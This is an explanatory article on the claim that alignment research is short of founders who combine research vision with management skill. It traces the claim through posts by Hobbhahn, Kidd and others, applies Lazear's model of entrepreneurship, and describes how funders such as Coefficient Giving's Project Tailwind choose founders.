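# Scarcity of founders who combine alignment research vision with management ability

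## The claim and the field it is about

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have their own alignment teams. Independent nonprofits and small companies, most of them only a few years old, also do alignment research. Many of the people who run or fund these independent organizations think there should be more of them, and attribute the shortage to a lack of people who could start one. They say a founder needs both research vision, meaning the ability to set a direction that others will join and fund, and the ability to build and manage the organization that carries it out, and that few people have both.

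### The organizations and their funders

Stephen McAleese counted 67 active technical AI safety organizations, with about 600 full-time staff in total, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). His category is somewhat wider than alignment research because it includes work on security and on measuring what AI systems can do. About three quarters of the entries in his table date from 2021 or later, and more than half had five staff or fewer. They include the big developers' safety teams, a British government institute and several university groups, so fewer than 67 are independent organizations. McAleese guessed each headcount from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and readers objected that his figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked low.

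Redwood Research, a typical independent nonprofit, works on AI control, meaning ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its users' aims. Some organizations have become companies. Apollo Research (2026), which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose) and setting up a team to build monitoring tools for AI agents.

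Most of these organizations sell little or nothing, so they depend on philanthropists, and one funder gives far more than any other. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, distributes mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025, while the next largest funder gave about $60 million. The nonprofit FAR.AI, for example, named Coefficient Giving among its principal backers for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), along with the foundation Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly passes on money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Anyone who wants to start an alignment organization has to convince some of this small group, and seldom has sales figures that could show a rejection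 was mistaken.

### Who does what

A founder starts an organization and is responsible for its direction and survival. A research lead chooses a team's projects and judges the results. Many research leads never run an organization because they work inside a university or a large developer, where someone else handles payroll. An operator is a co-founder or senior manager who handles hiring, money, legal matters, planning and staff but does not set the research agenda. In this field, a research agenda is a stated problem, an approach to it and a sequence of projects that a team could work on for years.

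A grantmaker investigates proposals and recommends grants for a funder. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that his staff also renew and enlarge past grants. When they see a gap that no applicant has offered to fill, they look for someone to found an organization that would.

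In small alignment organizations, the founder is usually also the research lead. MATS, a programme that places new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 31 people across the field for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024). It found that most small labs form around the ideas of one "Connector", its term for a strong conceptual thinker who links theory to experiment, and that this person started the lab to have a team to pursue those ideas. John Teichman, who ran 23 further interviews for MATS Research in late 2025, also described organizations in which one such person is the founder and everyone else runs experiments. A founder in this position also has to manage the organization or find someone who will.

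### Three statements in one

People who say that founders are scarce tend to run three statements together:

1. People with both research vision and management ability are rare.
2. Nothing else can do their job. Pairing a researcher with an operator does not work well enough, nor does teaching a researcher to manage, nor does housing several research agendas in one larger organization.
3. The number of such people therefore limits the number of alignment organizations.

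People who combine both abilities can be scarce without that scarcity limiting the number of organizations or the amount of good research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people have an agenda worth funding, 100 people could run a research organization, and 15 people belong to both groups. If every organization needs one founder who can do everything, the field can have at most 15 organizations. If a researcher can team up with an operator, the limit rises to 60, because there are fewer researchers than managers. In general, allowing such teams raises the limit from the number of people with both abilities to the size of the smaller group. And if one management team can look after four or five agendas, the number of good agendas being pursued is a better measure than the number of organizations.

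Even where nothing can replace these founders, their number limits the field only if nothing else runs out first. If funders have enough money, or enough time to investigate, for only ten organizations, fifteen able founders will not produce fifteen. Economists call the input that runs out first the binding constraint. Adding more of it would raise output, while adding more of the other inputs would not. The binding constraint can change within a year or two. Ambitious Impact, an incubator that trains and funds founders of new charities, wrote in *The current limiting factor for new charities* (2024) that for four or five years it had been limited by a shortage of the kind of person it looked for, but that early-stage funding had recently become the limit.

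### How the claim developed

An early version of the claim came from the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with funding from Open Philanthropy. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, and the project tried to help them start organizations, with AI risk as one cause among several. More than 250 people answered its survey. Fewer than 25 of them had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship, and the organizers estimated that one to three dozen people on their contact list of over 400 did. Later proponents of the claim mostly have not counted people. The organizers did, but they counted people with longtermist and entrepreneurial experience, and someone can have years of longtermist experience in policy or community work without having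 a research agenda. The organizers also suspected that their survey, which they had promoted only moderately, had missed many candidates.

The AI safety version of the claim comes from Marius Hobbhahn. In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023), published shortly after he founded Apollo Research, he wrote that people with both the entrepreneurial skill to build an organization and the technical talent to steer a good agenda "may just be fairly rare". He was more tentative than later uses of the claim suggest. He said he wasn't sure why the field had so few organizations, and offered this as one of four possible reasons. The others were a fall in available money after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a large donor; a lack of projects that could make good use of large grants; and caution among funders whose earlier bets had disappointed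 them.

Most of Hobbhahn's post argues for more organizations, starting with the field's unused talent. He estimated that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them, based on his own hiring round and on seeing whom other organizations turned away. The low figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He acknowledged that he had no solid method for this estimate.

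Hobbhahn then argued that if alignment is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed some 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000, a field of 100 to 500 people has to grow roughly a thousandfold. He expected very powerful AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted tenfold growth every two years. He thought existing organizations might grow tenfold in four years, but probably not in two. He called this part of his argument fairly speculative, and it depends on the comparison with two enormous engineering projects. Still, the field has grown much more slowly than his target. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to its technical staff, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about twelve years.

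Hobbhahn's other main point was that little is lost when a new organization fails. Even if more than half failed, he reasoned, many of their staff would otherwise have had no job in the field, and they would gain skills and move to an organization that had survived. He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year. His argument leaves out the burdens and risks for other people. Ajeya Cotra, then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical research grants, replied in the comments that seed grants to new organizations often bring complications that grants to academics do not, especially when the founders are younger and less experienced. She added that these grants took up staff time she didn't have. Another commenter worried that more independent organizations would mean more places where dangerous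 information could leak or someone could accidentally speed up AI capabilities, and preferred new teams under the control of existing organizations.

Hobbhahn thought the rare combination could be replaced. He wrote that research leadership is hard but people can learn it, and that good management depends mostly on whether an organization makes it a priority. Before he started Apollo he had worried about finding operations staff, but he no longer did. He also thought a founder could start without a great agenda, because a new group could spend a year replicating and extending other people's work until it had ideas of its own. The claim's usual wording comes from a sentence of his, but he accepted its first part only as a possibility and argued against the second.

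A few months later, Ben Snodin wrote that his team at the research organization Rethink Priorities had spent most of 2023 trying to launch projects on AI risk. One reason he listed for giving up was that the founder pool was somewhat weaker than the team had expected. He had low confidence in this because he had run only one full search for founders, and it was for a project that prepared students for careers in US policy, not for a research lab.

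Ryan Kidd made the stronger claim in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025). Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, which has grown from 15 participants to 175, according to BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He argued that the field drives away would-be founders by giving founders less standing than researchers, and he called training programmes and founders "the primary constraints" on its growth. His evidence was that mentor applications to MATS were growing 1.5 times a year, and student applications faster still, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25 times. The figures do show that people are waiting to enter the field, but they would look the same if it were short of money or of senior people to supervise newcomers, so they don't establish that a shortage of founders is the cause.

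One critic in the comments disputed the link between founders and growth, writing that anyone who merely wants the field to be bigger can join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can take in a lot of talent. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more for the field by starting a new research organization or training programme. Neither offered evidence beyond their own experience.

Caleb Parikh, who evaluates applications for the grant platform Lightcone Commons, agrees that founders are few but draws nearly the opposite lesson. In *If you want there to be more great organisations*, he blamed the shortage on how few people have deep knowledge of an important area and a vision for a project in it. He argued that programmes that make founding easier supply neither, and that they lower the bar by helping people get money or look better prepared than they are. He thinks the research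 half of the combination is the scarce part, and that people acquire it by working closely with those who already have it.

By 2026 funders were acting on the idea that the field needs founders. In April Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026), in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*, presented a new web page for founders on the grounds that a lack of organizations was at least partly holding the field back. In September Coefficient Giving opened a public call for founders, explaining on its *Project Tailwind* page that talent is the bottleneck and "institutions need founders". This claim is broader than Hobbhahn's, because the call covers auditors and other safety institutions as well as research groups, and the page does not require one person to supply both the research vision and the management. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* even advise some applicants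 to propose a new team inside an existing organization.

### Who has a stake in it

Hobbhahn called his post "certainly biased" because he had just started an organization of the kind he was recommending. Kidd declared an obvious conflict of interest, warned that his post contained many hot takes with less support than he would have liked, and credited ChatGPT as co-author. He also runs a programme whose graduates need jobs, which new organizations would provide. Robertson and colleagues built their page largely at Kidd's suggestion, so their agreement with him adds little independent support.

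Funders have their own reasons to see things this way, since a funder with more money than projects will naturally notice a shortage of people to fund. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also reports a shortage of its own staff time. In a post advertising grantmaking jobs, Muehlhauser wrote that grantmakers were the bottleneck. Each of them may be right, but they tend to report a shortage of the kind of person they are or are trying to recruit.

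The MATS interviews can't provide a more neutral view on this question because the interviewers mostly asked existing organizations whom they wanted to hire, and an organization that already has its founder rarely wants another. One reader of the 2024 report compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it would like. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations.

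## Why the two abilities seldom meet in one person

Someone setting a research agenda has to choose important problems that a small team can make progress on, judge what each result means, abandon work that is leading nowhere, and persuade good researchers to spend years on the plan. In alignment research, it can take a long time to learn whether these choices were right. One commenter on Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* wrote that founders constantly make hard judgements without mentors to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong.

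Many working researchers don't need research vision from day to day. MATS calls people Iterators if they have good judgement about experiments and work within an existing approach. Kidd gave himself as an example on the podcast Into AI Safety. As a physicist, he tested new hypotheses within established theories but didn't invent new theories. He had once asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, how to produce more people like Shlegeris. Shlegeris said he would have them read game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. Kidd explained that Shlegeris finds his ideas in these fields.

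Running an organization means hiring and sometimes firing people, planning their work, keeping to a budget and raising next year's money. Reading game theory teaches very little of this. Kidd thinks MATS outlasted most of the training and community projects that started in 2022, when money was plentiful, partly because it took dull things seriously, such as having a human resources department and a policy on participants' welfare. He thinks it probably mattered more that he had worked out how MATS's main funder made its decisions. He then set up a committee to choose MATS's mentors, made up of the experts the funder would have consulted.

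Research vision and management ability each take years of practice, and someone who spends those years on one has less time for the other. The two do overlap, since both involve recruiting researchers, and a funder who backs research will want to hear about the agenda as well as the budget. So there is some reason to expect people who are good at one to be good at the other more often.

### The arithmetic of combined abilities

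Suppose that a share p of some group can set an agenda and a share q can run an organization. If the abilities have nothing to do with each other, the share of people with both is simply p times q. If they are related, that figure needs a correction, and its size depends on the correlation coefficient r. This is 0 when the abilities are unrelated, positive when people with one tend to have the other, and negative when having one makes the other less likely. For two abilities that a person either has or lacks, r is the gap between the actual share with both and pq, divided by √(p(1−p)q(1−q)). Rearranging gives:

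share with both = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

In a group of 1,000 people where one in ten has each ability, pq is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With r = 0, ten people have both abilities. With r = −0.1, the share falls to 0.01 − 0.009 = 0.001, or one person. With r = 0.3, it rises to 0.037, or 37 people. The table adds a case with a less demanding standard, under which one person in five has each ability.

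| r | People with both, if 10% have each ability | People with both, if 20% have each ability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | 24 |
| 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 88 |

All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured r, the correlation between the two abilities, for alignment researchers. In the first case, the same 100 potential research leads and 100 potential managers could yield one founder or 37, depending on r. To measure r, someone would have to rate the same people on both abilities, including researchers who have never had a chance to manage anyone. The standard for each ability also matters a lot. When r is 0, doubling the share of people who meet each standard quadruples the number who meet both.

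Impressions from inside the field are a poor guide to how the two abilities are related. Suppose that r is 0 in the first case, and that the field consists of everyone who has at least one of the abilities. The field then has 190 people, of whom 90 can only set an agenda, 90 can only manage, and 10 can do both. Only a tenth of the people with research vision can manage, while everyone without it can, so anyone judging by their colleagues would conclude that the two abilities almost exclude each other. The correlation inside the field would indeed be −0.9, but the abilities would still be unrelated in the wider group, and there would still be ten potential founders.

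### Lazear's jack-of-all-trades

Economists have thought about a similar problem in ordinary business. The Stanford economist Edward Lazear (2003), in *Entrepreneurship*, modelled a person with two skills, x₁ and x₂, who can either work for someone else or start a business. An employee can specialize, so only the better skill counts. For an entrepreneur, the weaker skill sets the limit:

income as a specialist = max(x₁, x₂)

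income as an entrepreneur = λ × min(x₁, x₂)

In Lazear's model, a person starts a business if their weaker skill multiplied by λ, the market value of entrepreneurial talent, is greater than their stronger skill. Lazear uses the weaker skill because founders can hire specialists but have to know enough about each area to tell a good applicant from a bad one.

He illustrated this with two students who both scored 1200 on the SAT, the American university admission test. One got 800 in mathematics and 400 in the verbal part, and the other got 600 in each. If λ is 1.5, the balanced student would earn 900 as an entrepreneur and 600 as a specialist, so they start a business. The lopsided student would earn 600 as an entrepreneur and 800 as a specialist, so they take a job, and would start a business only if λ were above 2.

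Lazear concluded that founders should be common in trades whose skills resemble business skills, and rare in other trades. Someone who can follow a complicated insurance policy can probably also do accounts, so many insurance agents run their own agencies. Artistic talent seldom comes with business talent, so he expected most artists to have managers. Alignment research is probably closer to art than to insurance in this respect, though that is a guess.

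He also concluded that each additional independent skill a business requires shrinks the supply of founders. In the example with 1,000 people and r = 0, adding a third unrelated ability that one person in ten has, such as raising money from philanthropists, would cut the number of complete founders from ten to one.

In Lazear's model, a shortage of entrepreneurs partly corrects itself, because λ, the market value of entrepreneurial talent, rises until enough people find it worth switching. A nonprofit has no profits to pay out, and its funders have no particular reason to raise a founder's salary because founders are scarce. So a shortage of founders could last much longer in alignment research than in an ordinary market.

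Lazear tested the model on the careers of about 5,000 alumni of Stanford's business school, using a survey from 1997 (Stanford GSB 2005). A job counted as founding a business if the person was among those who started it. Foundings made up 3% of the jobs people took after fewer than three earlier roles, and 29% of those they took after more than 16. People accumulate roles as they get older, but the pattern remained when Lazear held years of work experience constant.

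A more serious problem is that founding a business itself adds to the count of roles, because founders do many things at once. Founders reported an average of 2.4 roles in businesses they had started, against 1.2 in other jobs. When Lazear counted every founding as a single role, the effect of the number of roles on the chance of ever starting a business fell by about half but didn't disappear. He also found that the roles people held before a job predicted whether that job was founding a business more than four times as strongly as the roles they held afterwards. He took this as a sign that people acquire breadth by doing different jobs and aren't simply born with it. Among the nearly 2,000 alumni whose course records he had, those who concentrated on one subject were less likely to start a business.

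Other economists have since found the same pattern in other data, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Masters of none*. One of them, Joachim Wagner, used a large representative sample of the German population, a useful check because Stanford MBAs are an unusual group.

None of this work was about researchers. In American survey data from 2002, Lazear found that engineers, mathematicians and computer specialists together made up only about 2% of people who ran their own incorporated businesses. He concluded that entrepreneurs needn't be superb at anything. The claim about alignment founders requires more, that they be good enough at research for other strong researchers to follow them. The evidence is also mostly about who starts a business, not who runs one well. It gives a reason to expect that a brilliant researcher with poor management skills will stay a researcher, but it can't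 show how many brilliant researchers have poor management skills.

### Temperament, status and pay

Kidd gave several reasons why the field has few founders, but only one is about r. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he wrote that the people who worry most about catastrophic AI risk tend to be sceptical, cautious and theoretical, while starting a company takes someone who enjoys courting investors and releasing unfinished products. If he is right, people drawn to the field by this concern are less likely to have a founder's temperament, which would lower r.

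He offered no data for this, and the little data Lazear had on temperament suggests the opposite. Alumni who stayed longer with each employer were more likely to start businesses, which Lazear would not have expected if founders were restless risk-takers. But job tenure is a crude measure of risk appetite, and Lazear left risk out of his model because he had no better measure.

One reader told Kidd that AI safety founders ought to be cautious, because an investor in an ordinary startup can lose only the money they put in, while the damage a safety organization can do has no such limit. On that view, a culture of caution doesn't reduce the number of suitable founders. Kidd replied that few safety startups could do much harm, though a new developer of frontier AI could.

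Researchers may also prefer research. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he finds managing people great fun but that many researchers do it "very grudgingly". In the comments on Kidd's post, a leader of Redwood Research admitted to being more interested in original intellectual work than was ideal for the organization. These remarks are about preference, and a grudging manager may still be competent, at least for a while.

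Status and pay affect what people with both abilities choose to do, but not how many such people there are. Kidd wrote that founders, besides having lower status, often earn less than researchers and have poorer access to the offices and advisers that matter. In Lazear's model, this means a high income for specialists and a low λ, so people with balanced skills would rationally stay in research. Kidd traced the imbalance to the field's origins among academics and individual technical workers. He also complained that podcasts and career guides focus mostly on researchers. On the podcast he added that when some of his staff told people at one of the field's shared offices that they worked in operations, they saw those people's faces fall.

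Some of Kidd's evidence is hard to reconcile with this. MATS hires only 2–3% of applicants for its operations jobs, so any stigma has not caused a shortage of applicants. The commenter who wrote about founders' hard judgements also thought that founding an organization already brings high status, at least once it has some momentum. Kidd took the fact that many successful founders, including Shlegeris and Hobbhahn, work in research-heavy roles as a sign of what the field rewards. It could equally mean that research organizations do better when a strong researcher runs them.

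The large AI developers make the choice harder. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, described machine-learning jobs in industry as among the most prestigious and best paid in the world. The researcher David Krueger told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that many researchers also feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. Some company employees have little more access to those models than academics do, but a founder still has to recruit people who think a company job would give them more, and may think so too.

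A study of China found no shortage of people with what it takes to become great entrepreneurs, but most of them were working elsewhere, according to the newsletter Thoughts in Between. Similarly, an alignment field with 37 potential founders, 30 of whom had taken jobs at large developers, would look much like a field that only ever had seven. Better pay and more prestige for founders could bring back some of the 30, but would not help the field that only ever had seven.

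Training programmes affect who enters the field. Kidd reported that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores all rose. Most participants become Iterators. The share who are Connectors, the strong conceptual thinkers, seems to have fallen, though he thought their number had grown with the programme.

On Into AI Safety he said that relatively few alumni become what he calls amplifiers, managers with enough technical background to read the papers and work closely with researchers. He knew of no good training programme for amplifiers, even though organizations with 10 to 30 staff want them more than any other kind of hire. Programmes that choose people mainly for research ability would tend to admit Lazear's 800/400 student and turn away the 600/600 one. Each intake could then be better at research than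 the last but include fewer people likely to found an organization.

### Whether a founder must also be a thinker

Habryka, who disputed Kidd's link between founders and growth, wants more people to start organizations, but he thought Kidd had the wrong kind of person in mind. In reply to *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that the best organizations came from people who "also wrote a lot" and developed a good understanding of the problem while running them. He added that even this wasn't a great predictor, and that he didn't know what was.

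He argued that an ordinary company learns from its customers whether it is making something useful, but an alignment organization has no comparable check. Its founder therefore needs their own understanding of the problem and their own way of noticing when the work has gone wrong. Otherwise, he thought, most young people the field urges to start something would end up building vaguely safety-related training environments for AI models and selling them to the large developers, which he suspected did more harm than good. He wanted would-be founders to write and publish first, or to spend substantial time learning from someone who had.

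Another commenter described the people Habryka had in mind as "reluctant founders", researchers who start an organization because they see work that needs doing and can't do it all themselves. This commenter was more sceptical of people who start out wanting to build something large. In a nonprofit, the commenter argued, such people respond to signals from funders, the large developers and the social prestige of the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which reliably reflects the quality of the research.

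Kidd replied that founders should work hard on their ideas, but that this needn't mean publishing original research or writing on forums. He knew of only two startups with AI safety roots that sold training environments or data, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. Habryka answered that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within a year or two.

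Kidd and Habryka disagree less about research organizations than they seem to. Kidd's list of successful founders includes people who run training programmes and shared offices, and his view that founders should not be expected to be researchers was mainly about them. He accepted that founders of research organizations should often be leading research papers too. Habryka applied his standard more widely, and thought MATS's biggest problem was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher, which made it harder for them to steer the programme.

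Habryka and Kidd's argument about MATS participants shows how hard it is to judge this kind of understanding. Habryka claimed that half of them could not really explain, at the end of a recent programme, why AI might threaten human existence. Kidd said this was wrong, but agreed that participants now probably spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they did three years earlier, which he thought was good. Someone who had taken part in both the fourth and eighth programmes guessed that quality had slipped slightly. They had met a few people in the eighth who seemed never to have thought about the danger, but believed that most were very concerned about it. None of the three had a test that the others would have accepted, and a funder looking for founders with good judgement has the same problem.

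### Whether a founder needs an original agenda

The number of people with enough research vision to found a group depends on how original their ideas have to be. Hobbhahn set the bar low because he thought a new group could work on other people's agendas until it had its own. Kidd's conversations support this view. The people he regards as typical Connectors, many of whom run labs, told him that they don't need more ideas at the moment but are short of people to carry out the ones they have. Kidd also listed lines of work that he thought could absorb many more researchers, including AI control and interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network).

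Lab heads, however, are likely to think their own ideas are good and to want more people working on them. If the important problems lie outside the current agendas, they aren't well placed to notice. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* similarly argued that a new organization is worth starting if it takes on a problem everyone else is neglecting. Someone who wants to do standard interpretability research can join the company Goodfire, and someone who wants to test models for dangerous abilities can join the nonprofit METR. The commenter therefore thought a fifth testing organization would add little. Kidd disagreed, because he counted only three or four testing organizations of a decent size and thought there was plenty of room for others to specialize, for instance in biological or cyber risks.

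Copying also shapes what a group does later. Groups that begin by copying tend to copy the work with the most jobs and the most established methods, and few organizations change direction completely once they have staff and a reputation. Hobbhahn may well be right that people's own ideas come with practice, but those ideas will probably be close to what they practised on. A group could instead spend its first year studying the problem until it has a new approach, but that is hard to do on short-term funding. A new team with six months of funding will pick work that is certain to show results by then, usually an extension of something well known. Two years of secure funding would make exploration much less risky.

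Founders who start with a familiar agenda still need judgement. The commenter who stressed how hard founders' decisions are thought that most attempts to start an interpretability organization were doomed, even though the agenda already exists. This commenter could think of almost no organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another reader asked about Apollo, Hobbhahn's own organization, and was told that its chief operating officer was highly experienced and had joined soon after it began, though apparently without a background in AI safety. Apollo fits Hobbhahn's view fairly well, and it also shows that a researcher can team up with an operator instead of having every skill.

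This dispute is about p, the share of the 1,000 people with enough research vision. If founders must produce an original agenda worth funding, and only 2% of the 1,000 could, then two people would have both abilities, assuming that one in ten could run an organization and that the two abilities are unrelated. If recognizing and extending a good existing agenda were enough, and 20% could do that, 20 people would have both.

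## How funders judge a prospective founder

In her reply to Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Ajeya Cotra also wrote that Open Philanthropy had "a different and higher bar" for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to do a doctorate, take a postdoc or move into the field. Since the person's research ability is the same, the higher bar must reflect something about running an organization.

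She said that seed grants tend to bring complications, which she didn't list, and that Open Philanthropy had no settled policy on them, so senior staff had to think through each one afresh. One likely source of complications is that a new nonprofit has only its founder and whatever board the founder has recruited, while a university already runs payroll for the academics it hosts and can step in if a lab goes badly. The funder also has little control over what a new organization becomes. Hobbhahn noted that OpenAI received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and then became one of the biggest contributors to the race for human-level AI.

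Founders also struggled to get funders to consider their proposals. Cotra had held off on open calls because she couldn't have kept up with the applications, and she spent much of her time on renewals and proposals passed on by existing advisers. Founders unknown to those advisers had no regular way to reach her. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, was not much more promising. One of its managers guessed in the same thread that even if donations doubled, the fund would back more independent researchers and existing grantees before most new organizations.

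By early 2025 this had begun to change. Coefficient Giving, then under its old name, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research. It invited requests ranging from small sums for using commercial AI models to seed funding for new research organizations. That call was organized around a list of research areas, whereas Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, is organized around founders.

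### Project Tailwind

*About Project Tailwind* describes the people Coefficient Giving wants as "philanthropic founders", who care more about solving big problems than about making big profits. Applicants need a theory of change, meaning an explanation of how their work would make a catastrophe less likely. Coefficient Giving warns that they will have to pursue it for years with little feedback, in a field whose experts disagree about basic assumptions, while also hiring, raising money and managing staff.

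It wants founders who are ambitious, move quickly, put impact first and can build excellent teams as they grow. It also lists more specific strengths, any one of which would make a candidate attractive:

- strong technical ability
- experience of building complex hardware, software or security-critical systems
- deep research expertise in machine learning or a related field
- experience in auditing, assurance or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses)
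- having founded or expanded a company, nonprofit, programme or event
- exceptional skill at explaining things to both technical and general audiences
- an excellent record of spotting talent

A prospective founder could meet this list with either technical or organizational strengths alone. Someone like the student in Lazear's example, who scores 800 in one subject and 400 in the other, has a chance, although everyone is required to build good teams.

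Coefficient Giving advises people not to found anything unless they can give it considerable time over several years. It also strongly recommends first talking to people already working on the problem, because an established organization may have expertise, relationships or scarce resources that a newcomer lacks. A founder can use a first grant to pay for this exploration.

Coefficient Giving first uses an automatic filter to remove submissions that have no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI or that its systems flag as AI-generated. Staff then invite promising candidates to send a proposal setting out their track record, relevant capabilities and vision. A short pitch meeting follows, and especially strong candidates can go straight to it. Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly and pay soon afterwards.

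Screening submissions for AI-written text saves scarce staff time, but it might have blocked Kidd's post on founders, which ChatGPT co-wrote. Detection software also makes mistakes, and Coefficient Giving does not expect to answer every submission, so a founder who hears nothing can't tell whether the reason was the idea, the number of applicants or the prose.

Successful applicants can get one of three sizes of grant:

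| Grant | Amount | Time span | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop the idea, build a team, test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand the organization |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | None stated | Start an organization with an outstanding team, or expand a proven one |

An individual can receive a pre-seed grant without setting up a legal entity. Seed funding requires either a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers the money for the project. Founders may pay themselves and their staff competitive salaries, which removes one of the deterrents Kidd complained about. Coefficient Giving will also consider public benefit corporations, but warns that grants to for-profit ventures take longer.

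The funder didn't know at launch how much interest the call would attract, and said it might stop accepting submissions if there were too many. No count of applications or grants appears to be public as of early December 2026. Even a nine-month grant made on the day the call opened would run until June 2027, so it is too early to tell how well the selection worked.

In its *Request for Proposals* (2026) for new grantmaking funds in global health, published the same week, Coefficient Giving promises at least ten pre-seed grants and at least three larger ones. Most recipients of a pre-seed grant may therefore not receive a larger one.

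### What a small first grant can reveal

Staged grants let a funder see how a founder runs a small team before paying for a large one. The savings depend on how much the funder learns from the first stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three in ten teams that look good on paper turn out to be well run, and that a full grant costs $10 million. Giving ten such teams full grants costs $100 million and produces three well-run organizations, at about $33 million each.

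Now suppose that each team first gets $1 million. The funder then gives full grants to 80% of the well-run teams and, by mistake, to 20% of the others. The first stage costs $10 million. On average 2.4 well-run teams and 1.4 badly run ones go on to the second, which costs $38 million. The total is $48 million for 2.4 well-run organizations, or $20 million each. In general:

cost per well-run organization = (a + b[sh + (1 − s)f]) / (sh)

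Here a is the size of the first grant, b is the size of the second, and s is the share of teams that are well run. The funder continues funding a share h of the well-run teams and a share f of the others. If the trial is less revealing, so that h is 60% and f is 40%, the cost rises to about $31 million, only slightly less than giving everyone a full grant would cost. If the funder's choices are no better than a coin toss, it rises to $40 million. Staging the grants also loses some well-run teams, on average 0.6 of the original three in the first version.

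A funder probably learns little about a founder's management from a pre-seed grant at the lower end of Tailwind's range. At $300,000 per person, the top of the range in Hobbhahn's "starter package", $2 million pays for nearly seven people for a year, while $200,000 doesn't pay for one. With seven people, a funder can see whether the founder hires well, keeps staff, stays within budget and ends projects that aren't working, but with one, the funder can judge only the research and the plan. Managing seven people is also easier than managing 50, so even a good trial leaves the funder unsure how well the founder would manage at later stages.

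Coefficient Giving lets grantees apply for seed funding, the next stage, within three months if they have tried a few ideas and one is gaining traction. That is a reasonable test of an idea, but a founder may have hired almost no one by then.

A funder that is confident enough can skip the small grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving recently approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Coefficient Giving also committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. To speed up such decisions, it now requires active approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

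A Fields Medal is very strong evidence of research ability, but it isn't evidence that someone can run an institute. The funder may have known more about Tsimerman's management plans than it has published, and calling the grant "initial" leaves it free to stop. Still, it committed a sum in the middle of the seed range before it could have seen him manage anyone at the institute.

### How three other funders decide

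The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a lot of weight to individual enthusiasm. An application goes first to its "speculators", trusted people who approve smaller, faster grants from budgets of their own. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval. More than 95% of the applications that the fund evaluated in past rounds had already received a speculation grant, so an application without one is seldom evaluated.

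Applications that pass then go to a panel of recommenders, who are only required to skim each one. Each recommender states how much good an additional dollar to each applicant would do at each level of funding. A recommender might rate the first $100,000 for a new lab very highly and the next $100,000 much lower. Tallinn rates the recommenders in a similar way, according to how much he wants to defer to each. Software combines these ratings into grants, which he can adjust. The round takes six to eight months.

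The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its S-Process to favour applicants whom at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows the effect. The Charter Cities Institute, which does not work on alignment, received $119,000 although two recommenders publicly disowned the grant. Timaeus, a young alignment research group, received $343,000 from the round's main panel, although a simulated recommender that averaged everybody's ratings would have given it nothing.

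Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, describes its process in *Grantmaking*. Staff begin with a longlist drawn from their own research and a network of experts, so a founder unknown to the staff and these experts has no obvious way to be considered. They then ask nine questions about each of the most promising projects. One is how competent the key people are, and others cover the project's likely effects, cost-effectiveness, risks and what would happen without the grant. Staff recommend a grant if at least two of them find it exceptional. The donor gets a written report that includes the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of what it will achieve.

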